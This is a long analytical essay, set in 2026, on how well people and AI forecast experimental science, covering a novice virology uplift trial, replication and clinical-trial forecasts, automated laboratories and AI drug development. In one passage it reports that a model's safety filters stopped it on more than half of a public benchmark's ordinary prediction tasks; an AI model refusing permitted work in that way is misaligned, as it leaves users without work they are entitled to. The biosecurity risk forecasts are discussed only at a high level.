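Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second one, having seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They now expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

The narrow range for 2026 shows how closely the forecasters agreed, but not how confident they were. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a new group of 77 would score outside the range of 6% to 7.5% about four times in five, because five successes is the only count inside it.

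Forecasters were right to abandon their 27% estimate, but 7% may be too low, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants. Forecasters who attribute the first result to poor manual skill would expect a better model to change little, while those who attribute it to poor planning would expect a larger change.

The trial changed the forecasters' views of the wider danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to suppose that a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. A fivefold increase in the success rate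 would roughly double their initial median, which suggests that they think whether AI leads to an outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skill.

### A test that AI passed years early

In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had expected.

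Some of that error concerned what virologists and AI models could already do. The institute compared the model with the human teams only after seeing the forecasts, so participants had to guess both how well a team of virologists would do and how fast AI would improve. They may have overrated the virologists, underrated the AI models available at the time, or both.

Still, when one organisation asked similar kinds of people about AI and practical virology, they underestimated how well AI would do on a written test but overestimated its effect in the novice laboratory trial. This contrast is the best evidence for the view that forecasters go wrong when an outcome depends on physical work. A simpler explanation for part of this contrast is that by August 2025 the forecasters may have known that o3 had done surprisingly well on the written test, and overcorrected by raising their forecasts for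 the trial.

A forecast about mathematics also turned out to be too slow. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys specialists about AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025), on science and medicine, collected answers from 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which mathematicians needed no laboratory to check, on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. One event cannot refute a 6% estimate, but it is evidence that the estimate was too low.

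Forecasters do not always underestimate AI on computer-based tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of several benchmark scores with the results and finds that most of the median forecasts were close. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was about 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the best score was 72% when the forecasts were made. Forecasters expected it to reach close to 90% by the end of the year, but it reached only about 80%.

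Scored forecasts about laboratory science are harder to find. The public forecasting site Metaculus has resolved questions about AI benchmarks, such as *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, to which the answer was no. But there appears to be no published accuracy score for its laboratory questions as a group, and none of LEAP's laboratory questions appears to have resolved yet. Forecasts unrelated to AI provide more evidence on how well people predict experiments.

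### Predicting whether cancer experiments would replicate

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 novices, most of them trainees in molecular biology, to predict the results of the first six mouse studies in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology before they were known. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original. When Benjamin and colleagues scored the forecasts, results were available for five of the studies, and none had replicated on either measure.

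The experts' average Brier score on statistical significance was 0.55, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. On effect size it was 0.26, no better than that rule. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Experts did slightly worse on studies close to their own research (0.61) than on the others (0.52), although the difference could be due to chance. Highly cited experts did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic.

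Five studies are too few to show how often cancer experiments replicate, and because all five failed, any pessimist would have looked skilful. The overconfidence is harder to attribute to chance. If each study really had a 75% chance of success and they were independent, all five would fail about once in a thousand times.

Benjamin and colleagues give two possible explanations. The experts may have put too much faith in the original findings, or they may have underestimated how hard it is for a new laboratory to repeat someone else's method. Only the second is about bench skill, and the forecasts don't distinguish between them. The project's later troubles with protocols, glowing tumours and missing materials make the second explanation plausible. Researchers could separate the two by asking experts for the chance that an experiment runs as planned, and then for the chance that, if it does,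 it confirms the original finding.

### Investigators on their own clinical trials

A larger study from the same research group separated scientific forecasts from operational ones. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues wrote to the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that their own trial would show a significant benefit, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish by its registered date.

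| Event | Average forecast | Actual | Brier score | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 104 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 281 |
| Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 536 |

The investigators overestimated the probability that the treatment would work by 16 percentage points and the probability of finishing on time by 59 points. They could tell good treatments from bad ones to some extent. In pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher probability of success about 76% of the time. The equivalent figure for finishing on time was 55%, barely better than chance.

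The investigators would have predicted the schedule more accurately from historical records. About 27% of similar trials had finished on time, and an investigator who gave that figure as the forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with the actual average of 0.52.

The scoring was strict, since a trial that closed a day late or recruited 99 of 100 patients counted as a failure. Only one investigator in six replied, and those who did may have been unusually hopeful. Investigators also have reasons to promise sponsors an early date. None of this is likely to account for a gap of 59 points. The gap fits the history of gene therapy and fusion, where predictions of timing were wrong even when the science eventually worked. But slow patient recruitment is a different problem from a lack of laboratory skill, and people also underestimate how long office and construction projects will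 take.

Specialists can also overestimate how long a result will take, as did the 28 experts whom Kimmelman's group surveyed about COVID-19 vaccines in June 2020. A month earlier, most respondents in a survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers expected a vaccine within 18 months. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, which reports that earlier survey, describes this as very optimistic, but the first vaccine took about seven months.

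### Overestimated effects outside the laboratory

Social scientists often test whether a message, a payment or a training course changes what people do. These tests need no cell cultures and rarely depend on manual skill, so forecasts of their results show how people predict effects when laboratory work is not involved.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of 100 projects posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. Results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of what the researchers tried. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and those who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate, as with the cancer experiments. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger.

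Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found across five studies that 640 professional behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse. They too overestimated effects.

These findings can both be true. Suppose that three programmes raise school attendance by 1, 2 and 3 points, and that experts predict 2, 4 and 6. The experts have ranked the programmes perfectly, but their errors of 1, 2 and 3 points are the same as if they had predicted no effect. Their forecasts would be very useful for choosing a programme, but somebody would have to halve them before using them to judge how much it will achieve.

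The median forecast for the novice trial could be an ordinary case of this, in which forecasters heard about a promising treatment, AI, and expected it to do more than it did. Economists and machine-learning experts also overestimated AI's help in a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, which involved no laboratory work. They predicted that AI would cut the time experienced programmers needed for a task by nearly 40%, but the programmers took 19% longer with it. The trial had only 16 programmers, who used early-2025 tools on projects they already knew well.

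### AI systems as forecasters of experiments

If AI could predict experimental results, researchers could skip some experiments. That would lower *n*, the number of experimental cycles, and also help people who forecast what laboratories will achieve.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions from studies in physics, chemistry and biology. The studies appeared after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen them in training. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a description. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

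The experts were better than the models at judging which of their own predictions were likely to be right. Sehwag and colleagues asked both groups to rate how far each result could be predicted without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which predictions to act on and which to test.

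The SciPredict results also suggest that experts are not always overconfident. In the cancer survey, more confident experts made worse forecasts, but experts in SciPredict judged the limits of their knowledge well when asked whether anyone could know the answer without an experiment. That question may prompt people to think about what could go wrong, although the two surveys differed in many other ways.

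Later tests let the AI work for much longer. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a computer with a graphics processor, web access and up to eight hours for each task. The agents had to rank a set of experiments by their results. In one task, they ranked 13 versions of a copper-catalysed reaction, which differed only in one added chemical, by how much product each made. The answers to 100 public tasks came from recent papers, which the agents were forbidden to look up. Another 16 private tasks came from unpublished experiments.

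Tu and colleagues scored each ranking with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is here the number of experiments in the ranking and *d* is the difference between an experiment's predicted and actual place. With four experiments, swapping the middle two gives 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average on the public tasks, 0.478, but its safety filters stopped it on more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and averaged 0.431. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, when guessing would get 50%.

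GPT-6 Astra took 4.8 times as long at its highest reasoning setting as at the medium one, but its average score was slightly lower. The 95% interval rules out a gain of more than 0.031. Agents often used the extra time to simulate something that was easy to calculate but did not determine the measured result. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, these simulations had low predictive validity, and running more of them could not raise it.

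The agents' rankings also agreed with each other (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). The agents relied on the same simple rules, such as that increasing some property always improves the result. A researcher who asked several models and found that they agreed would therefore trust their rankings too much.

The public scores probably understate how well agents do on ordinary experiments. Tu and colleagues left out experiments in which the result simply rises or falls with one quantity, and they chose many tasks partly because GPT-6 Astra scored poorly on them. They chose the private experiments without using model scores, but the agents did no better on those. The eleven set-ups that completed at least nine private tasks had average scores between 0.21 and 0.41.

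Two private tasks used solutions of the same lithium salt in different solvents. All thirteen set-ups ranked the solutions by electrical conductivity almost perfectly, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. Twelve gave a scorable ranking of the solutions by the range of voltages each could withstand, but they did no better than chance, and some did much worse, with scores of −0.55 to 0.07. Both properties had to be measured in a laboratory, so a forecaster who knew only that a question depended on lab work could not have known which property the agents could predict.

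Training may improve this kind of judgement. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of results from published biology studies and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. The models' Brier scores were about the same as those of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Unlike the cancer researchers, the models were underconfident. A model that Igoe and colleagues trained for the task was 2.5 times as efficient as the best general model at choosing a sequence of experiments. This directly reduces *n*, but the test used published results, and a working laboratory would also have to cope with experiments that fail.

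The best human forecasters still outperform AI systems on general questions. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat the top AI systems on 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The tournament covered topics from elections to natural science, so it is weak evidence about laboratory questions.

### AI, the bench or effects in general

A general tendency to overrate AI cannot explain these results, because forecasters expected progress on the virology test years too late, and probably did the same for mathematics. They overestimated how much AI would help people, which is different from how well AI performs by itself. The programmers' trial suggests that this mistake also occurs outside laboratory work, and the social science studies suggest that it occurs even when AI isn't involved. The largest part of the superforecasters' error in the novice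 trial probably came from overestimating the effects of promising ideas.

Misjudging how laboratory work will go is a separate error, and the evidence for it is weaker. That evidence comes mainly from the forecasts of 17 virologists, who expected 30% of untrained people to complete the core tasks without any AI, and from five cancer experiments whose failure has two possible explanations. The trial investigators were badly wrong about their dates, but much of that error came from the optimism common among people who plan projects.

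Forecasts of a computer-based trial would help to separate the two errors. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks at a computer, but there appears to be no survey of what forecasters expected beforehand. If they had expected a tenfold gain, their overestimate for the wet lab would look like part of a general tendency to overestimate AI. If they had expected about a twofold gain, as they did for the wet lab, they would have underestimated AI on the computer tasks, and physical work would be a much better explanation for their wet-lab error.

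## Observation of working laboratories: scientists' reports and automated experiments

If slow physical work limits what AI can do for science, scientists who already use AI should be running into that limit. In September 2026, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published evidence that many are. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed about 15 million anonymised conversations with Google's Gemini models, and compiled a list of 2,690 specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold.

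### What scientists report

About three quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time. The headline figure of nearly seven hours a week is the average for this group only, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the other scientists saved nothing, the average for the whole sample is about five hours. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the scientists put nearly 30% of the saved time into producing more research, about 20% into experiments and data collection, and about 20% into harder problems.

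About 44% of the scientists also said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, presents this as part of the reason AI has changed biology and chemistry less than mathematics.

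These figures are easy to overinterpret, since more than half of the scientists did not report a downstream shift. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer when the team asked scientists what most held back their research, but only 24% chose them (30% in the physical sciences and engineering). The sample includes computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom have no laboratory, so the share among wet-lab biologists may be higher.

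A growing backlog is also hard to interpret because a count of it includes both weak hypotheses, which do little harm if the laboratory ignores them, and good ones that nobody has time to test, which are a loss. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble (2026), for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

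Scientists spent some of the time they saved with AI on checking its output. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. At the average saving, more than a quarter is over 1.7 hours a week. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share. In wet-lab science, checking a prediction often means running an experiment, so some of the same work is counted both as checking time and as part of the experimental bottleneck.

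Nearly half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. This could mislead forecasters. If scientists move towards questions with plenty of data and answers that are easy to check, AI will appear to succeed more often, even if it makes no progress on the questions they left behind.

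The survey has two weaknesses that probably exaggerate how much scientists use AI and gain from it. First, Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Of their respondents, 47% used AI every day and only 7% rarely or never. In a 2026 poll by the journal *Nature*, 25% used AI daily for research and 34% never did (BizPac Review, 2026). Second, people judge their own time savings badly. The experienced programmers in METR's trial believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them down.

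Logs of scientists' AI use don't rely on memory, but they can still be skewed by who takes part. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Data analysis and modelling were the most common research use of Gemini, at about 42%. The most common use therefore differs between the two companies' logs, but the main uses in both are desk tasks.

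Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions and a survey of 528 scientists to estimate how much AI could speed up each field. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI took over every non-physical task and research budgets stayed the same, output in computing, mathematics and statistics would rise 15 to 16 times. In biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work, it would rise three to four times. Amdahl's law alone would limit the increase in these fields to 2.5 times. The estimate is probably higher because, as in Benjamin Jones's model, laboratories spend the money they save on more of the remaining work.

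The modelled gains from current AI are 1.96 times in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry, a fairly small gap that becomes large only if AI gets much better. These figures are calculated from assumptions about tasks and costs, and nobody has observed gains of this size. They leave out much of the spending on equipment and materials.

About 40% of the 528 scientists thought that AI would carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, about 64% expected it by 2035, and 16% thought it would never happen. Most worked in the life and health sciences and already knew AI well. Anyone scoring these forecasts will first have to decide whether a project counts as independent AI research if a person does the pipetting.

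### A convenient paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to measure AI's effect on physical research far better than a survey could. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists gained most because they were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test.

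Optimists could cite this result as a large gain in a science that depends on experiments, and sceptics could cite it as proof that human judgement still mattered. Google DeepMind linked to it in an essay from the same month, *A new golden age of discovery* (2024). The following spring it appeared in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), and the editors later added a warning to the article. MIT announced on 16 May 2025, after an internal review, that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn.

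A forecaster who relied on the paper should return to their earlier view. MIT's statement is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists, because data that nobody can trust do not support either conclusion. The episode is a reason to ask, before quoting a striking number, whether anyone outside the project has seen the data or repeated the work.

### A-Lab and its disputed materials

One way to clear a backlog of hypotheses is to build an automated laboratory, in which software chooses experiments and robots run them with little human help. The best-known attempt is A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it tried to make in 17 days of continuous operation.

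The team gave A-Lab a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published papers proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other software compared the X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target compound. If less than half of the product was the target, an algorithm chose a different recipe.

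A-Lab tested 355 recipes, and 37% of them worked. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 35 of its 41 compounds, and the algorithm that learned from failures added the other six. Most of the reported success therefore came from knowledge in earlier papers and from robots that could try many recipes quickly.

Solid-state chemists soon questioned whether the compounds were new. Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues examined each product in a 2024 paper and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The most common problem, affecting about two thirds of the claimed successes, was disorder. The calculations had assumed that each element sits at its own fixed positions in the crystal, but similar metals often share the same positions at random, and many of these disordered versions were already known. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns.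 The critics also found that the automated analysis had fitted many of the patterns poorly.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could do a better analysis of the X-ray data, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did follow hundreds of recipes without anyone at the bench, but it does not support the claim to have found new materials. The wording of a forecast therefore matters, since a prediction that robots would run hundreds of syntheses in under three weeks would have been right, while a prediction of 40 new materials would have been wrong if the critics are correct.

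The disputed results came from weaknesses in prediction and interpretation, both of which A-Lab's developers had handed to computers, rather than from a lack of manual skill. An experienced crystallographer would have suspected disorder in these compounds, partly from a sense of what usually happens with such metals. Some of that sense may be what Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, but the critics wrote down the parts that mattered here.

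### How to measure the speed-up

Researchers who build automated laboratories often describe the benefit with an acceleration factor:

*AF* = *n*(reference) / *n*(AI)

*AF* is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number an AI-guided method needs. If random choices take 60 experiments to find an alloy of a given strength and the AI takes ten, *AF* is 6. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), Adesiji, Brown and colleagues reviewed published values of *AF* and found a median of 6, although the values varied widely. *AF* tended to be larger when there were more quantities to adjust, since random choices do worse as the number of possible combinations grows.

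A factor of 6 means only that the AI needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference method, which is often random sampling or close to it. If the AI needed 10 experiments and the reference method needed 60, an experienced chemist, who does not choose at random, might need 20, or twice as many as the AI. The factor also depends on the target, and is close to 1 when the target is easy because both methods reach it quickly.

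The acceleration factor measures only the reduction in *n*, the number of experimental cycles (or of experiments, if the laboratory runs them one at a time). It does not account for how long each one takes or how long the robots took to install. Suppose a project needs 60 one-day experiments. With a factor of 6 it needs ten, which saves 50 days. If the laboratory spent 180 days setting up its robots, it would not save time overall until the fourth such project, and only if the same set-up suited all four.

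Forecasts that extrapolate from a laboratory's hourly output also leave out breakdowns and maintenance. Volk and Abolhassani proposed in 2024 that automated laboratories should report how long they have actually run, with and without help, along with their throughput, precision and use of materials. In one of their examples, a chemical reactor could run alone for only two days before an ingredient degraded, but ran for up to a month when people kept replacing that ingredient. A forecaster who multiplied the reactor's hourly output by the hours in a month would be assuming that someone was there to replace it.

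### What AI did in laboratories in 2026

By 2026, general-purpose AI models were designing physical experiments and sometimes running them. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026) describes an extended version of Co-Scientist, the Google system that had chosen possible liver drugs for Gary Peltz. Part of the work was to grow single-layer films of the semiconductors molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide. Growers heat the ingredients until they evaporate, then let them settle and react on a surface. The result can depend on details of the furnace. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), a systematic review that covers molybdenum disulphide, cites one study devoted to the shape of the crucible.

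Google's laboratory used a home-built furnace, so published recipes could not be relied on to work unchanged. A Gemini model adapted the recipes to the equipment in minutes, and all three films grew on the first attempt. This is evidence that such adjustments do not always require months at the bench. But the test did not include an experienced grower, who might also have succeeded on the first attempt, and a method with a 50% success rate would produce three successes in a row one time in eight. People also ran the furnace and knew it well enough to state its constraints.

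The same project also tried a less familiar material, an MXene, which is a layered compound of metal and carbon. Co-Scientist designed a safer route to it and worked with a semi-automated reactor to make it. The product had layers and shared important structural features with the intended MXene, but Schmidgall and colleagues say they need further experiments to confirm the arrangement of its atoms. This caution is sensible after the dispute over A-Lab. In a separate biological test, the system predicted how colonies of engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical that switches on a gene. Its predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements, which could not have been in its training data.

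OpenAI's work with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a laboratory that others can use remotely, involved far more experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove that bottleneck. The goal was to make protein cheaply without living cells. Technicians break cells open and keep the machinery that builds proteins, then add DNA, energy sources and salts. Dozens of ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

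GPT-5 designed the mixtures and analysed the results, while robots moved the liquids, kept them warm and measured the glow of a fluorescent test protein. They ran 36,000 reactions over six months, according to R&D World. People still prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved some of the protocols. SynBioBeta reports that the cost of the reaction components fell to $422 per gram of protein from a previous record of $698, a saving of 40%. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, adds that each litre yielded 27% more protein. If both figures use the same baseline, the mixture became about 23% cheaper per litre, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the saving.

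The comparison was with another team's published record. To measure GPT-5's contribution, OpenAI would have had to give human scientists or an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and the same number of reactions. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, gives much of the credit to the robots. According to the summary of *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview on the investor Sequoia Capital's site, the system won by working around the clock and sharing data across a hundred hypotheses at once, without being smarter than scientists. Kelly sells access to such robots, but his explanation is plausible because 36,000 reactions, run one at a time at an hour each, would take about four years of nonstop work.

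The Ginkgo laboratory's improvement took six rounds in six months, or about a month per round on average. Each round was very large, but Google's aptamer project, with people at the bench, completed a round in ten days. The Ginkgo result also covers only one protein, made in one type of cell extract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

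Anthropic has worked mainly on connecting AI models to machines. Laboratory instruments from different makers usually cannot exchange data, and specialists may spend weeks or months linking them. In 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories access to its Model Hardware Standard, a common set of commands that lets an AI agent read from and control any device with a programmable interface. The company says the standard cuts the time needed to link instruments to hours or minutes.

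At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used the standard to coordinate a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras spread over three incompatible computers. Researchers there could run a series of drug-dose experiments about three times faster than with their earlier procedure. Part of that gain may come from connecting the machines, since an ordinary program could then have coordinated them too. At QuEra, a maker of quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. If the laser drifted ten times a day, a person would have to step in about once every two weeks.

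Anthropic has also used its Claude models to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many medicines do. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August 2026, reports at least one working design for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound. Protein engineers once spent months on each target, and even with specialised AI models they usually needed days or weeks to run the software. Laboratory tests of the designs still take weeks. Claude therefore shortened the design stage, which was already getting faster, although a high success rate should also mean fewer rounds of testing.

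According to Sina, Reuters reported in mid-September that Anthropic had built its own biology wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area. This suggests that the company thinks its models lack experiments and fresh data. The lab is too new to show how well those models can run a laboratory.

| Project | What the AI did | What people did | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and colleagues: semiconductors | Adapted recipes to the furnace | Stated constraints, ran the furnace | None | Three films grown at the first attempt |
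| OpenAI and Ginkgo: protein production | Designed and analysed 36,000 reactions | Prepared and loaded ingredients, improved protocols | Previous published record | Component cost 40% lower |
| Anthropic's hardware standard at Carnegie Mellon | Coordinated the instruments | Set up and described the instruments | The same laboratory's earlier procedure | About three times faster |
| Anthropic: protein design | Designed the proteins | Tested them in a wet lab | None | Designs bound 14 of 15 targets |

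The four projects are good evidence that AI can now do useful experimental work in these settings, but weak evidence of how much it speeds up a laboratory, because none of them compared AI with skilled people who had the same equipment, time and money. Companies also choose which projects to announce, so a forecaster would learn more from a list of every project they started, including those that produced nothing.

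### What remains hard to automate

James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder. The 2026 projects fit that description, since they mixed liquids, heated powders, adjusted lasers and tested purified proteins. None required a robot to handle a mouse or judge whether it was ill, though drug developers have to do a great deal of such work before a trial.

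Zou also says that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. In response, Kelly estimates that overhead such as people, space and equipment makes up 95% of the cost of an ordinary laboratory, whereas ingredients could make up 90% of the cost of an automated one, and each dollar would produce ten times as much data. If so, each test would be cheaper, but a laboratory that wanted to test ten times as many AI-generated hypotheses would still need nearly ten times as much material. It would therefore have to choose which hypotheses to test, even if it had idle robots.

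Annalisa Pawlosky, a Google researcher who works on Co-Scientist, said in 2025 that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to deciding which ones to run, according to R&D World. Her view is compatible with what the surveyed scientists said a year later, though the two sound like opposites, because choosing well matters more when more experiments are waiting to be run. A long queue would also make the agents' poor ranking of next experiments in the LabBench test more harmful.

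An AI model can misdiagnose a physical problem that would be obvious to a person. When Genentech, a drug company, tried the hardware standard on a routine protein measurement, foam in the samples caused errors. Claude treated the errors as software bugs until the researchers explained that the cause was physical. Anthropic attributes such mistakes to Claude learning about the physical world from text and images, and says that its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. An agent that keeps debugging its code while the samples foam can waste a night of robot time, so the need for an expert nearby limits how far a laboratory can run unattended.

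### Turning skill into data

Automated laboratories might reduce the problem of tacit knowledge even if they never worked faster than people. A robot needs explicit instructions, so somebody has to specify details such as the stirring speed that delayed the Berkeley and Boston laboratories by a year, and the machine can record them every time.

The hardware standard gives each device labels in ordinary language, where users can record facts that its software does not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. Anthropic says that much of this information has so far existed only in paper manuals, on somebody's computer or as tacit knowledge. An AI agent can interview the user and write the labels, which collects what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. The interview will miss details that neither the user nor the agent thinks to raise, such as the position of the TEA laser's capacitor.

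Machines can also develop their own skills and write them down. During tests of the standard, Claude aligned a laser by adjusting it slightly, using a camera to see how the beam moved, and trying again. It then turned what it had learned into a script that aligns the laser with a single command. Another laboratory can copy the script in seconds, but may need to change it for a different laser.

Automation works best when sensors capture whatever matters, as when a camera records where a laser beam lands. The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire relied on a faint track of grease, and a machine would have needed both a way to detect the grease and a reason to look for it. Foam is an intermediate case. Now that Genentech's researchers have explained it, someone can add a warning to the device's label, and people should not have to tell other agents about it. Nobody knows how many such surprises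 occur in a typical laboratory, but a count of human interventions per hundred runs, published over several years, would show whether they are becoming less common.

The data that automated laboratories record may prove more valuable than their speed, since a lack of suitable data is one likely reason AI models predict cell responses so poorly. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a facility called DREAM Cloud Lab, Sina reports. Researchers will describe what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and automated equipment will make and test them and return the results to the model. The plan is to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. The Protein Data Bank took nearly 50 years to collect just over half as many structures.

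## Observation of drug development: promised dates and clinical results

Drug companies tell investors when they expect to start a trial or report its results, so they leave behind more forecasts with dates than most laboratories do. The date of the first human dose is also easy to check.

### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design medicines, building on AlphaFold's success with protein structures. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

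Quartz reports that in May 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg he "misspoke" and had been referring to pre-clinical work, which the company had begun. He would not name the drug or the disease. If we accept the correction, he may not have missed the 2025 date, but then investors learned very little from the forecast, since nearly every drug company does pre-clinical work. In July 2025 the company was also publicly describing a plan to develop its own drugs and "put them into human clinical trials" (Fortune, 2025). A grader should score the words that listeners heard, and by that standard the forecast failed.

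The new date has not yet passed, but it is close. In April 2026 Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that human studies were near but gave no firm date, according to Mugglehead's *AI-designed drugs near human trials as AlphaFold enters clinical phase*, whose headline goes further than its text. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive pre-clinical results in cancer and immune disease. Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials", again without a date. The company has now raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

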